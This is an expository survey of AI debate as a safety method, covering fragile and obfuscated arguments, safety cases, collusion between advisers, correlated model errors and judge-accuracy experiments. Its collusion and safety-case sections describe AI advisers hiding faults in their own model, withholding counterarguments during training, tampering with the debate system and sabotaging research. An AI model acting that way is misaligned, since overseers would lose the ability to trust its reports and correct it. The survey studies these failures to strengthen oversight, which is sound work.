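An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't make a big difference to the probability of its conclusion. More precisely, it has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose two-thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most sound studies do. Overturning the majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. This limit is four times the chance of error in a single favourable study, so the argument has a stability of 4.

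An argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true has a stability of 100. The estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one subclaim is false, giving each a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. If all 100 are true, the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

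So a true argument can lose because it is fragile. The estimator has the same doubts about it as about an obfuscated argument, so the procedure cannot accept fragile true arguments without risking accepting obfuscated ones. A prover needs only one stable argument for a true answer, but it may not always have one. Mathematical proofs are clearly fragile, since one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that advisers could write proofs in a form that a computer can check and use debate for claims that depend on less exact evidence.

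Brown-Cohen and Irving showed in their first version that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten newspaper articles about the same medical trial, for example, are not independent evidence.

Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think the result should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. It had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the new procedure solved the original physics examples.

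### Penalising fragile arguments directly

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, makes it an explicit rule that fragile arguments lose. The first adviser divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second adviser shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those subclaims, the first loses. Otherwise, the second adviser chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

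For example, suppose an adviser says that 66 out of 99 published papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough to establish it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the adviser is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of picking one the adviser is wrong about. If the judge can check the paper directly, ten such debates will expose the adviser about 95% of the time. A claim that survives all ten therefore has a ratio of about 20.

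If the adviser says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would change the conclusion. Checking one of those 50 at random may have only a 2% chance of finding the mistake, and the opponent would have to check 48 of them to find it 95% of the time. The opponent can instead win by pointing out that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, even if 50 papers really do support the claim. An argument that rests on many weak considerations, as moral arguments often do, is safe from this objection only if those considerations clearly favour one side.

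When subclaims have subclaims of their own, the chance of catching a liar falls with each level. If the chance is 25% at each of three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the liar, and about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom level if each claim has 99 subclaims.

This procedure improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for each adviser whatever the other does. But it does not solve the problem of fragile arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no procedure can do substantially better for arguments of this form if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. The proof applies even if the second adviser is completely honest and works with the judge.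 To do better, a debate would have to use something else, such as the opponent's knowledge of the problem or some regularity in how people judge.

### Whether robust arguments need an opponent

If an argument's conclusion would hold despite many errors, the judge may not need a second adviser. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate depends on two equally capable advisers, one of which is truthful. They show how a judge can check a single adviser's work with few human judgements, provided that the conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the answers behind it were wrong. For instance, if the conclusion would hold with up to 5% of the answers wrong, an adviser defending a false conclusion must have falsified more than 5% of them, and about 60 random checks will find a false answer 95% of the time.

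Later questions may depend on the answers to earlier ones, so an adviser that learns which answers the judge will check could adjust the others to match. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the adviser commit to its answers beforehand with a checksum, a short code calculated from all of them. Their approach doesn't help with ordinary fragile arguments either. They cite a proof that checking a single adviser efficiently is impossible in general when the conclusion depends on every answer being right.

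In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the opponent only has to understand the argument's structure and choose subclaims at random, without knowing which are false. A judge with a computer might be able to do this without an opponent. An opponent is most valuable when it knows where the flaw is, but an obfuscated argument is designed to hide the flaw from it.

### Experiments that would settle how common the problem is

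Nobody yet knows how often AI advisers could use obfuscated arguments successfully. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may be rare, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because most things an adviser knows have a short and stable justification. Barnes thought the honest advisers in the physics debates might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a better procedure could recognise when an adviser could have found any flaw that existed. Its failure to find one would then count in the argument's favour, as it does for the short proof about RSA-2048.

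Irving agreed that the question needs experiments and said studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He wanted more debates with human participants and new sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

Barnes argued that experiments should use well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and should test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers more often test whether debate beats some other method by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Raising judge accuracy from 60% to 65% can be statistically significant, but if judges err equally often on true and false claims, it raises the likelihood ratio of a verdict only from 1.5 to 1.9. An accuracy of 95% would give a ratio of 19. Irving also preferred a high standard and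 thought it had set the original experiments apart from some later ones.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The advisers can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest adviser could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't reveal that it isn't the textbook's. The honest adviser would have to explain why a textbook would be unlikely to prove the theorem that way, and that kind of expert intuition is hard to break into steps.

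### What a safety argument based on debate would have to assume

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the system might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

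Their argument is that debate training can make the system honest on all but a small share of questions, that continued training can keep the share small once the system is in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors. This depends on several assumptions:

- **The advisers explore good strategies during training.** An adviser might avoid using a strong counterargument so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule this out yet, although they list several ideas.
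- **Obfuscated arguments don't win, and enough questions have stable arguments.** They had prover-estimator debate in mind, but think that a better procedure could take its place.
- **People's judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.** When Charlie Steiner asked in the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people consistently overrated claims that sound positive, Irving called such systematic errors a big issue. A prover could exploit them by choosing its subclaims accordingly.
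- **A few mistakes can't do much harm.** In the example, the system that runs experiments works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the company then resets it. The questions exclude value judgements.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind in 2025. Some of the assumptions matter more for safety than others. If the advisers hold back their best arguments or people reward wrong answers, the system may be dishonest without anyone noticing. If stable arguments are rare, the system would probably leave many questions unanswered, which would make it a safe research assistant but not a very useful one.

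## Collusion and shared errors between advisers

Debate protects a judge only if the advisers really oppose each other. Zero-sum rewards give them a reason to, but they can still fail to do so in four ways. Suppose two builders are bidding to replace a roof, and the homeowner asks each to criticise the other's plan.

| Failure | What the builders do |
|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | They meet beforehand and promise not to mention each other's cheap materials |
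| Tacit cooperation | They have competed for years, and each goes easy on the other because the other has done the same |
| Shared interest | Neither mentions that the old roof is sound, because both would lose the job |
| Shared blind spot | Both learned from the same outdated manual, and neither knows that the tiles they recommend crack in frost |

Builders with a shared interest don't need to trust each other or even to have met, because each keeps quiet for its own benefit. This is still collusion, like explicit agreement and tacit cooperation, because both builders gain at the homeowner's expense. A shared blind spot is different because neither builder is holding anything back, so paying them more to win would not help.

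### Why OpenAI insists on zero-sum rewards

Suppose an adviser gets one point for winning a debate and none for losing. If two evenly matched advisers ignore each other's lies, each gets half a point on average. Either could get the whole point by exposing the other's lies. An agreement can't make both better off, because the points always add up to one.

Suppose both advisers get a full point whenever the judge thinks they are both honest. Two advisers that tell the same lie get a point each. An adviser that exposes the lie gets at most one point, and nothing if the judge doesn't believe it, so it has no reason to expose it. OpenAI rejected this kind of reward because a judge can only reward what looks honest.

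*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) takes the opposite view and proposes a collaborative debate. It lists three problems in transcripts of ordinary debates: dishonest advisers misinterpreted the task, dishonest advisers misled the judge by sounding too confident, and advisers repeated each other's arguments almost word for word. In the collaborative version, both advisers aim to reduce uncertainty about the right answer. They must also support their claims with exact quotations and look for flaws in their own arguments.

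Exact quotations would be just as useful in a zero-sum debate. The shared aim is harder to turn into a reward, because developers need to know the right answer to measure how much an argument reveals about it. If nobody knows the answer, developers can only reward arguments the judge finds informative, and the advisers can again gain by agreeing on a lie.

### When repeated debates make cooperation pay

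Repeated interaction often helps rivals cooperate. Two shops on the same street may both keep their prices high, without having to discuss it, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

OpenAI argues that repeating debates doesn't change the best strategy, even if advisers remember earlier ones. Shops that collude on prices would lose their extra profits if they started competing, but two advisers that take turns winning each average half a point per debate, the same as if they competed. An adviser can do at least as well by treating each debate separately.

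This is true only if the advisers care about nothing except their scores. Suppose both also want to hide a fault in the model they are copies of, because people would stop using the model if they knew about it. Keeping the fault secret is worth v points per debate to each adviser. An adviser that reveals it wins the current debate, but the two then compete in every later one. If each debate matters δ times as much to them as the one before, they can sustain their silence when

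v ≥ 0.5 × (1 − δ)

In a single debate, δ is zero, so the secret has to be worth at least half a point. If δ is 0.99, the secret only has to be worth 0.005 points. So a preference far too weak to affect one debate can support cooperation over many. The advisers might still compete, because neither gains by staying silent if it expects the other to talk.

OpenAI also considers an adviser that tampers with the computer system running the debate so that both advisers win every time. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but once the tampering has succeeded, it wins without reporting anything.

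A slight preference can matter even in a single debate. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models advisers that know the right answer. Each mainly wants the judge to choose its answer, but would very slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. The advisers choose between two answers in turn. The judge must accept a unanimous answer without a debate. If the advisers disagree, the answer more advisers chose wins, and the right answer wins ties because it is slightly easier to argue for.

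With two advisers, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could win by contradicting it. Adding a third adviser makes all three lie. If the first two gave different answers, the third would decide which one wins. It would share the credit with one other adviser either way, so its slight preference for the lie would lead it to support that answer. The first two can predict this, so they lie as well.

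If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the advisers slightly prefer the judge to be right, the results reverse, and the advisers lie when there are two of them but tell the truth when there are three. The model is artificial, because the judge takes arguments at face value and can't reject a unanimous answer. But it gives a reason not to treat agreement between advisers as proof, or to assume that adding another adviser with the same motives will help.

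Buhl and colleagues suggest a test for whether an adviser is withholding good counterarguments. Developers keep that adviser fixed while they train its opponent further. If the fixed adviser's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that it wasn't withholding them.

### What competition reveals

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) compares what a judge learns from advisers who collude with what the judge learns from advisers who act independently. In its model, each adviser publicly chooses which tests to run, sees the results privately, and can then prove to the judge what it found. Advisers who collude choose an outcome that no change could make better for one of them without making it worse for another.

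An adviser can add to what the judge learns from the others but can't remove any of it. Any adviser that would gain from the judge knowing more can run the extra test itself. So when advisers act independently, information stays hidden only if no adviser wants to reveal it, whereas a colluding group might hide information that one member would rather reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica conclude that the judge tends to learn more when advisers act independently, when there are more of them, and when their interests conflict more.

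These comparisons apply only when one outcome reveals everything the other does and more. Otherwise, competition can make the judge worse off. For example, advisers may end up revealing facts of little use to the judge even though everyone would have preferred different ones.

The judge learns everything in the only equilibrium if some group of advisers has zero-sum interests and at least one adviser in that group has a payoff that isn't proportional to the judge's confidence. The second condition matters because a judge who updates correctly expects new evidence to leave their confidence unchanged on average, so an adviser with a proportional payoff gains nothing on average by revealing more. On a question with two answers, a reward for winning meets this condition, because small changes in confidence affect the payoff only when they change the verdict.

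The results need several strong assumptions:

- Tests cost nothing, and every adviser can run any test, including exactly the same one as another adviser.
- The advisers have no private information before they choose their tests.
- The judge updates perfectly on all the evidence, however much there is.

AI advisers usually know a great deal before the debate begins, so the results are only a rough guide to debate.

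### What a shared interest can hide

Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate their results with a trial. Before any tests are run, the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely. A prosecutor working alone would choose tests that lead to a conviction 60% of the time. A defence lawyer working alone would run no tests, and the judge would always acquit. When both take part, they reveal everything and the judge convicts only the guilty.

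In another version, the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the judge must decide whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The lawyers want opposite verdicts. But neither wants terrorist organisations to learn about the CIA's methods, so the lawyers would reveal nothing if they colluded.

If the lawyers act independently, what they reveal depends on how much they care about keeping the secret. If they care moderately, they might leave the judge only 75% sure of whichever answer seems more likely. If the confession had a 30% chance of being legal, the judge would then be right 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% from always acquitting. The lawyers' opposed rewards for the verdict did not prevent this, because they still shared an interest in keeping the secret. Milgrom and Roberts's condition that someone must want the truth known fails for the same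 reason.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe two firms advertising competing products. The consumer always learns whether one product is better than the other, but may not learn whether both are good or both are bad. A judge could likewise learn from a debate which of two plans is better without learning that neither is safe.

Advisers can be useful without having completely opposed interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems. Each aims for good patient treatment but is also biased towards one company's drugs. Every drug has one manufacturer, so if all the companies take part, these biases cancel out when the systems' interests are averaged.

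Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the advisers' interests matches the user's, competition between the advisers can serve the user about as well as one adviser that fully shares the user's interests. The proof assumes that the user knows how each adviser will respond in conversation, and that an adviser with the user's interests could lead them to the best decision. But averaging can't remove a bias that every adviser shares, such as favouring drugs over exercise.

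### Whether many different systems would collude

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people can prevent collusion even among AI systems much more capable than themselves. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an adapted version with comments from 2025, collusion is easier when a few similar systems can communicate freely, meet repeatedly and observe each other's actions. It is harder when many different systems have limited communication, each makes a single decision without knowing the history, and one defector is enough to expose the rest.

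Drexler thinks developers would want most of the second set of conditions anyway, because competing proposals improve answers, different critics catch different mistakes, and using fixed models for one problem at a time gives more stable results.

Adding more systems can make a deception much more likely to be reported. If each system independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 81% with two systems but only 12% with 20.

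Sceptics doubt that the decisions would be independent. Very capable systems might infer that they would all do better by staying silent, and predict each other's choices well enough to rely on the others' silence. If all 20 make the same decision for the same reason, and there is a 10% chance that they decide to report, the chance of silence is 90%, and adding more systems doesn't reduce it. Making them opponents doesn't solve this if only their scores are opposed. Two advisers whose goals both favour less human control could gain from the same deception, even though only one can win the debate.

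The objection assumes that the systems have goals beyond their current task. A system whose only goal is to give one good answer has nothing to gain from a general agreement to deceive people. Drexler tries to make such agreements difficult even for systems with wider goals, but neither side has a proof. His argument also offers little reassurance about a debate between two copies of one model, because there are only two systems and they are similar. Such a debate relies almost entirely on zero-sum rewards to prevent collusion.

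### When both advisers are wrong

Advisers can fail to correct each other even when neither is deceptive. Suppose both learned the same outdated dose for a medicine, and neither learned about the new trial that supports the correct one. An adviser that has to defend the correct dose can't cite that trial, and its opponent may win with evidence that both accept as sound.

Suppose debate normally gives judges an accuracy of 90%, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. But on a fifth of questions both advisers share a mistake, and the judge follows it. The judge's accuracy over all questions is then

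0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If the errors are evenly spread between the two answers, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. A better debate procedure can help only on questions where the advisers don't share an error. Even if the judge always got those right, accuracy would be 80% and the ratio would be 4.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random choices would have matched only a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so as models improve, they may share a larger proportion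 of their remaining mistakes.

When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote can't help when only one model is right, but in a debate that model might persuade the judge. The difficulty is choosing it as an adviser without already knowing that it is right.

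Several studies report the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

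In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Human annotators were much more independent, with votes equivalent to 5.8 independent ones. However, the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the majority.

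Asking the same model again is even less useful. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. Repeated runs of one model typically had a correlation close to 1, compared with about 0.6 for models from different families. These figures describe underlying judgements rather than observed errors, so they are not directly comparable with Kohli's. With a correlation of 0.6 and voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right only about 86% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

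### From correlated errors to weaker verdicts

The correlation between two advisers' errors determines how often neither knows the right answer. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

The table below assumes that the judge is right 90% of the time if at least one adviser knows the answer, and always wrong if neither does.

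| Advisers | Correlation | Both wrong | Judge accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with identical errors | 1 | 20% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Different models, with Kohli's average correlation | 0.39 | 10% | 81% | 4.2 |
| Models with independent errors | 0 | 4% | 86% | 6.4 |

Using a different model as the second adviser would therefore close about 40% of the gap between the ratio for identical copies and the higher ratio for independent advisers. The true benefit could be smaller, because an adviser that knows the answer may still lose to an obfuscated argument.

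### Which remedies help with which failures

Four remedies are to use advisers from different developers, start each debate with copies that have no memory of earlier debates, reward a third adviser for exposing the other two, and give human experts access to the evidence and the advisers' records.

| Remedy | Explicit agreement | Tacit cooperation | Shared interest | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
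| Different developers | Makes it harder | Makes it harder | Helps if their interests differ | Helps somewhat |
| Fresh copies | Removes memory of past promises | Removes the history it depends on | No help | No help |
| Third critic | Helps if the critic is not part of it | Helps if the critic is not part of it | Helps if the critic does not share the interest | Helps if the critic knows what the others missed |
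| Human experts with access | Can expose it | Can expose it | Can expose it | Can correct it if they know more or can check |

For avoiding shared errors, choosing a different model matters more than choosing a different company. After allowing for other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for ability and subject. But different models are less likely to be evenly matched, which makes the verdict weaker evidence.

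Deleting advisers' records of earlier debates makes it harder for them to reward each other for past silence. But copies of the same model still have the same knowledge and preferences. If two copies want to hide a fault in their model, both may stay silent about it even if neither remembers doing so before.

A third adviser who acts as a critic needs a different reward from the other two. If it is rewarded for giving the answer the judge accepts, it may do best by joining the majority, as the third adviser does in Sornwanee's model. A reward for proving both advisers wrong gives it a reason to disagree. It should also lose points for false objections, or it will object to everything. The surveyor in the earlier roof example has this kind of reward, but a surveyor who learned from the same manual as the builders still won't know that the tiles crack in frost.

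**Human experts.** Experts are useful because they are less likely to share the advisers' interests and tend to make different mistakes. They need access to the original evidence, since the advisers' arguments may omit relevant parts of it. They can't check every debate, but they can investigate a random sample to estimate how often the advisers share mistakes. If shared mistakes affect a fifth of questions, checking 14 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works only on questions that experts can answer reliably, and debate is most needed on the questions they can't. An estimate based on easier questions may be too low, because it misses shared mistakes that experts can't recognise.

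## How accurately people and models judge debates

Even when two advisers oppose each other as intended, the judge has to choose the right one. To measure how often judges do, researchers use questions whose answers they already know.

Carro and colleagues collected one judgement from each of 507 people. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said what they believed about a topic in general. About half held a false belief, for instance that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements that were more specific, such as the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false one that it funded research into such flights and later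 decided that they weren't viable.

Next, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for each statement, and the participant chose again. In one debate, an adviser pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde entered service in 1976, and its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Because the researchers had told participants not to look anything up, a participant who had never heard of Concorde could not check which adviser was right.

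| Procedure | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 1.4 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 1.7 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 1.9 |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had judged the same debate, rather than recruiting the groups separately.

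Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Debate raised their confidence from 58% to 68%. Jones and colleagues found a larger effect in their first experiment, where a single model argued against people's answers to the questions they were least sure about. Confidence on those questions rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

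### Whether a ratio of 1.4 is enough to act on

The ratios in the table assume that judges make both kinds of error equally often. If so, an undecided person who learns only the verdict of one of these judges should be 58% confident in it, or 65% confident if the verdict comes from a weighted vote. If accepting a false claim would do nine times as much harm as accepting a true one would do good, accepting a claim is worthwhile only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. An undecided person would need a ratio above 9 to be that confident.

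The ratios are also imprecise. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%, or ratios from 0.9 to 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate helped people, but not that their final verdicts were better than a coin toss. For the weighted vote, the plausible range is about 54% to 75%, or ratios from 1.2 to 3.

The ratio also depends on what the judges believed at the start. Those who began with the true general belief went from 61.7% correct to 70.2%, a ratio of 2.4. Those who began with the false belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%, a ratio of 0.8, so they were still wrong slightly more often than right. The overall ratio of 1.4 combines the two groups, which the researchers deliberately made about equal in size. If four in five judges had started with the true belief, the same results would give an accuracy of 65% and a ratio of 1.9,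 even though the debates would have been no better.

People's verdicts are more likely to be right when they are confident. In a larger pool of people who had judged debates, 61% were right. Of the roughly 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. That is three right verdicts for every wrong one, still far short of nine.

### Judges who already have strong opinions

Belief bias makes people too accepting of arguments for what they already think, so debate should be less useful on subjects where they have made up their minds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on one such subject, COVID-19. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viruses. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with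 access to relevant sources, and participants could ask them questions.

Judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over the same number of consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0%, but sceptics went from 59.3% to 64.3%, and debate's advantage over consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change, and debate's lead over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so it was apparently smaller on climate.

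In consultancy, judges sided with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. In debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, which would give a ratio of 2.3 if their errors were evenly spread.

Comparing people's answers before and after each session shows what the second adviser contributed. The last column of the table below shows how much more often people changed a wrong answer than a right one. Unlike accuracy, this ratio isn't raised by answers people already knew.

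| Experiment | Procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Likelihood ratio of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |

In both experiments, debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy. It did better because people abandoned far fewer right answers. A lone adviser arguing for a wrong answer can talk people out of a right one, whereas in a debate one adviser always defends the right answer. Only four people in the first row's group abandoned a right answer, so the true value of the 3.3 there could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9.

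These figures also suggest that debate could make well-informed judges less accurate. If judges correct 45% of their wrong answers and abandon 15% of their right ones, debate helps only those who start out right less than 75% of the time. Judges who started at 90% would fall to 81%. Well-informed people may be harder to mislead than this calculation assumes, but neither experiment tested people who already knew most of the answers.

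Belief bias did not stop people from learning. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with the false general belief improved more than those with the true one, although they had more room to improve and the difference is only suggestive. Some people judged a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as when the question matched the debate. What they learned may therefore carry over to related statements, but their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

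Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Expressing no opinion, by answering 50% every time, would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than judges did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

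### Model judges

Paying people to judge debates is expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues had their debates judged by several models that were less capable than the advisers.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Likelihood ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 |
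| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 0.9 |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Some of these verdicts pass the threshold of 9, but mainly because the models could already answer the questions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a ratio of 13 before it read any debates. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned about 10% of its right answers, much like the human judges, but corrected only 18% of its wrong ones.

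To get model judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then seemed to treat debates as support for whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though both shifts could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the instructions told models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they were given strong reasons, so the results may partly show how models handle conflicting instructions.

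Rahman and colleagues got better results from models that imitated their human participants, including their age, politics and views on COVID-19. These judges were 78.5% accurate after debate, or about 3.7 correct judgments for each incorrect one. GPT-4o without a persona was 69.8% accurate, about the same as people.

### Information that the judge lacks

Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps judges most when it gives them information they lack, and less when they have to revise a belief. Earlier experiments fit this explanation.

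In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns each. They found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. They hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judges had not read, Michael (2024) writes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the story. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy by a lone adviser, and their confidence was more realistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

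Rahman and colleagues note that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where AI advisers could read a story that the judge could not. That is about 7 correct judgments for every wrong one, the strongest result for human judges in these experiments. It fits the theory of verifiable evidence, because an opponent can quote any important passage that an adviser leaves out.

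*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then tested model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They did clearly better with debate than alone only when the advisers had a text that the judge lacked, and even then they did no better than judges who could read the text. When everyone had the same information, debate helped slightly or not at all.

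Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The lone adviser usually argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the adviser scores 50%. Michael points out that the AI judge in one experiment believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. With such a judge, debate could beat consultancy and still do little better than chance.

### An opponent that is better at finding errors

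A judge can have all the relevant information and still miss a mistake. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One adviser solved the problem and defended its solution. A second model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison procedure had no critic, but the adviser still defended its own solution. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy, because the adviser never has to argue for an answer that conflicts with its own.

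The researchers tried five pairings of advisers and judges. In three, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. This can raise the likelihood ratio considerably. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. If a critic lowers the 30% to 21%, the ratio rises to 4.3.

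In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and its presence made the judge check less. For example, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge did its own checking in 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise what it had said instead of testing it.

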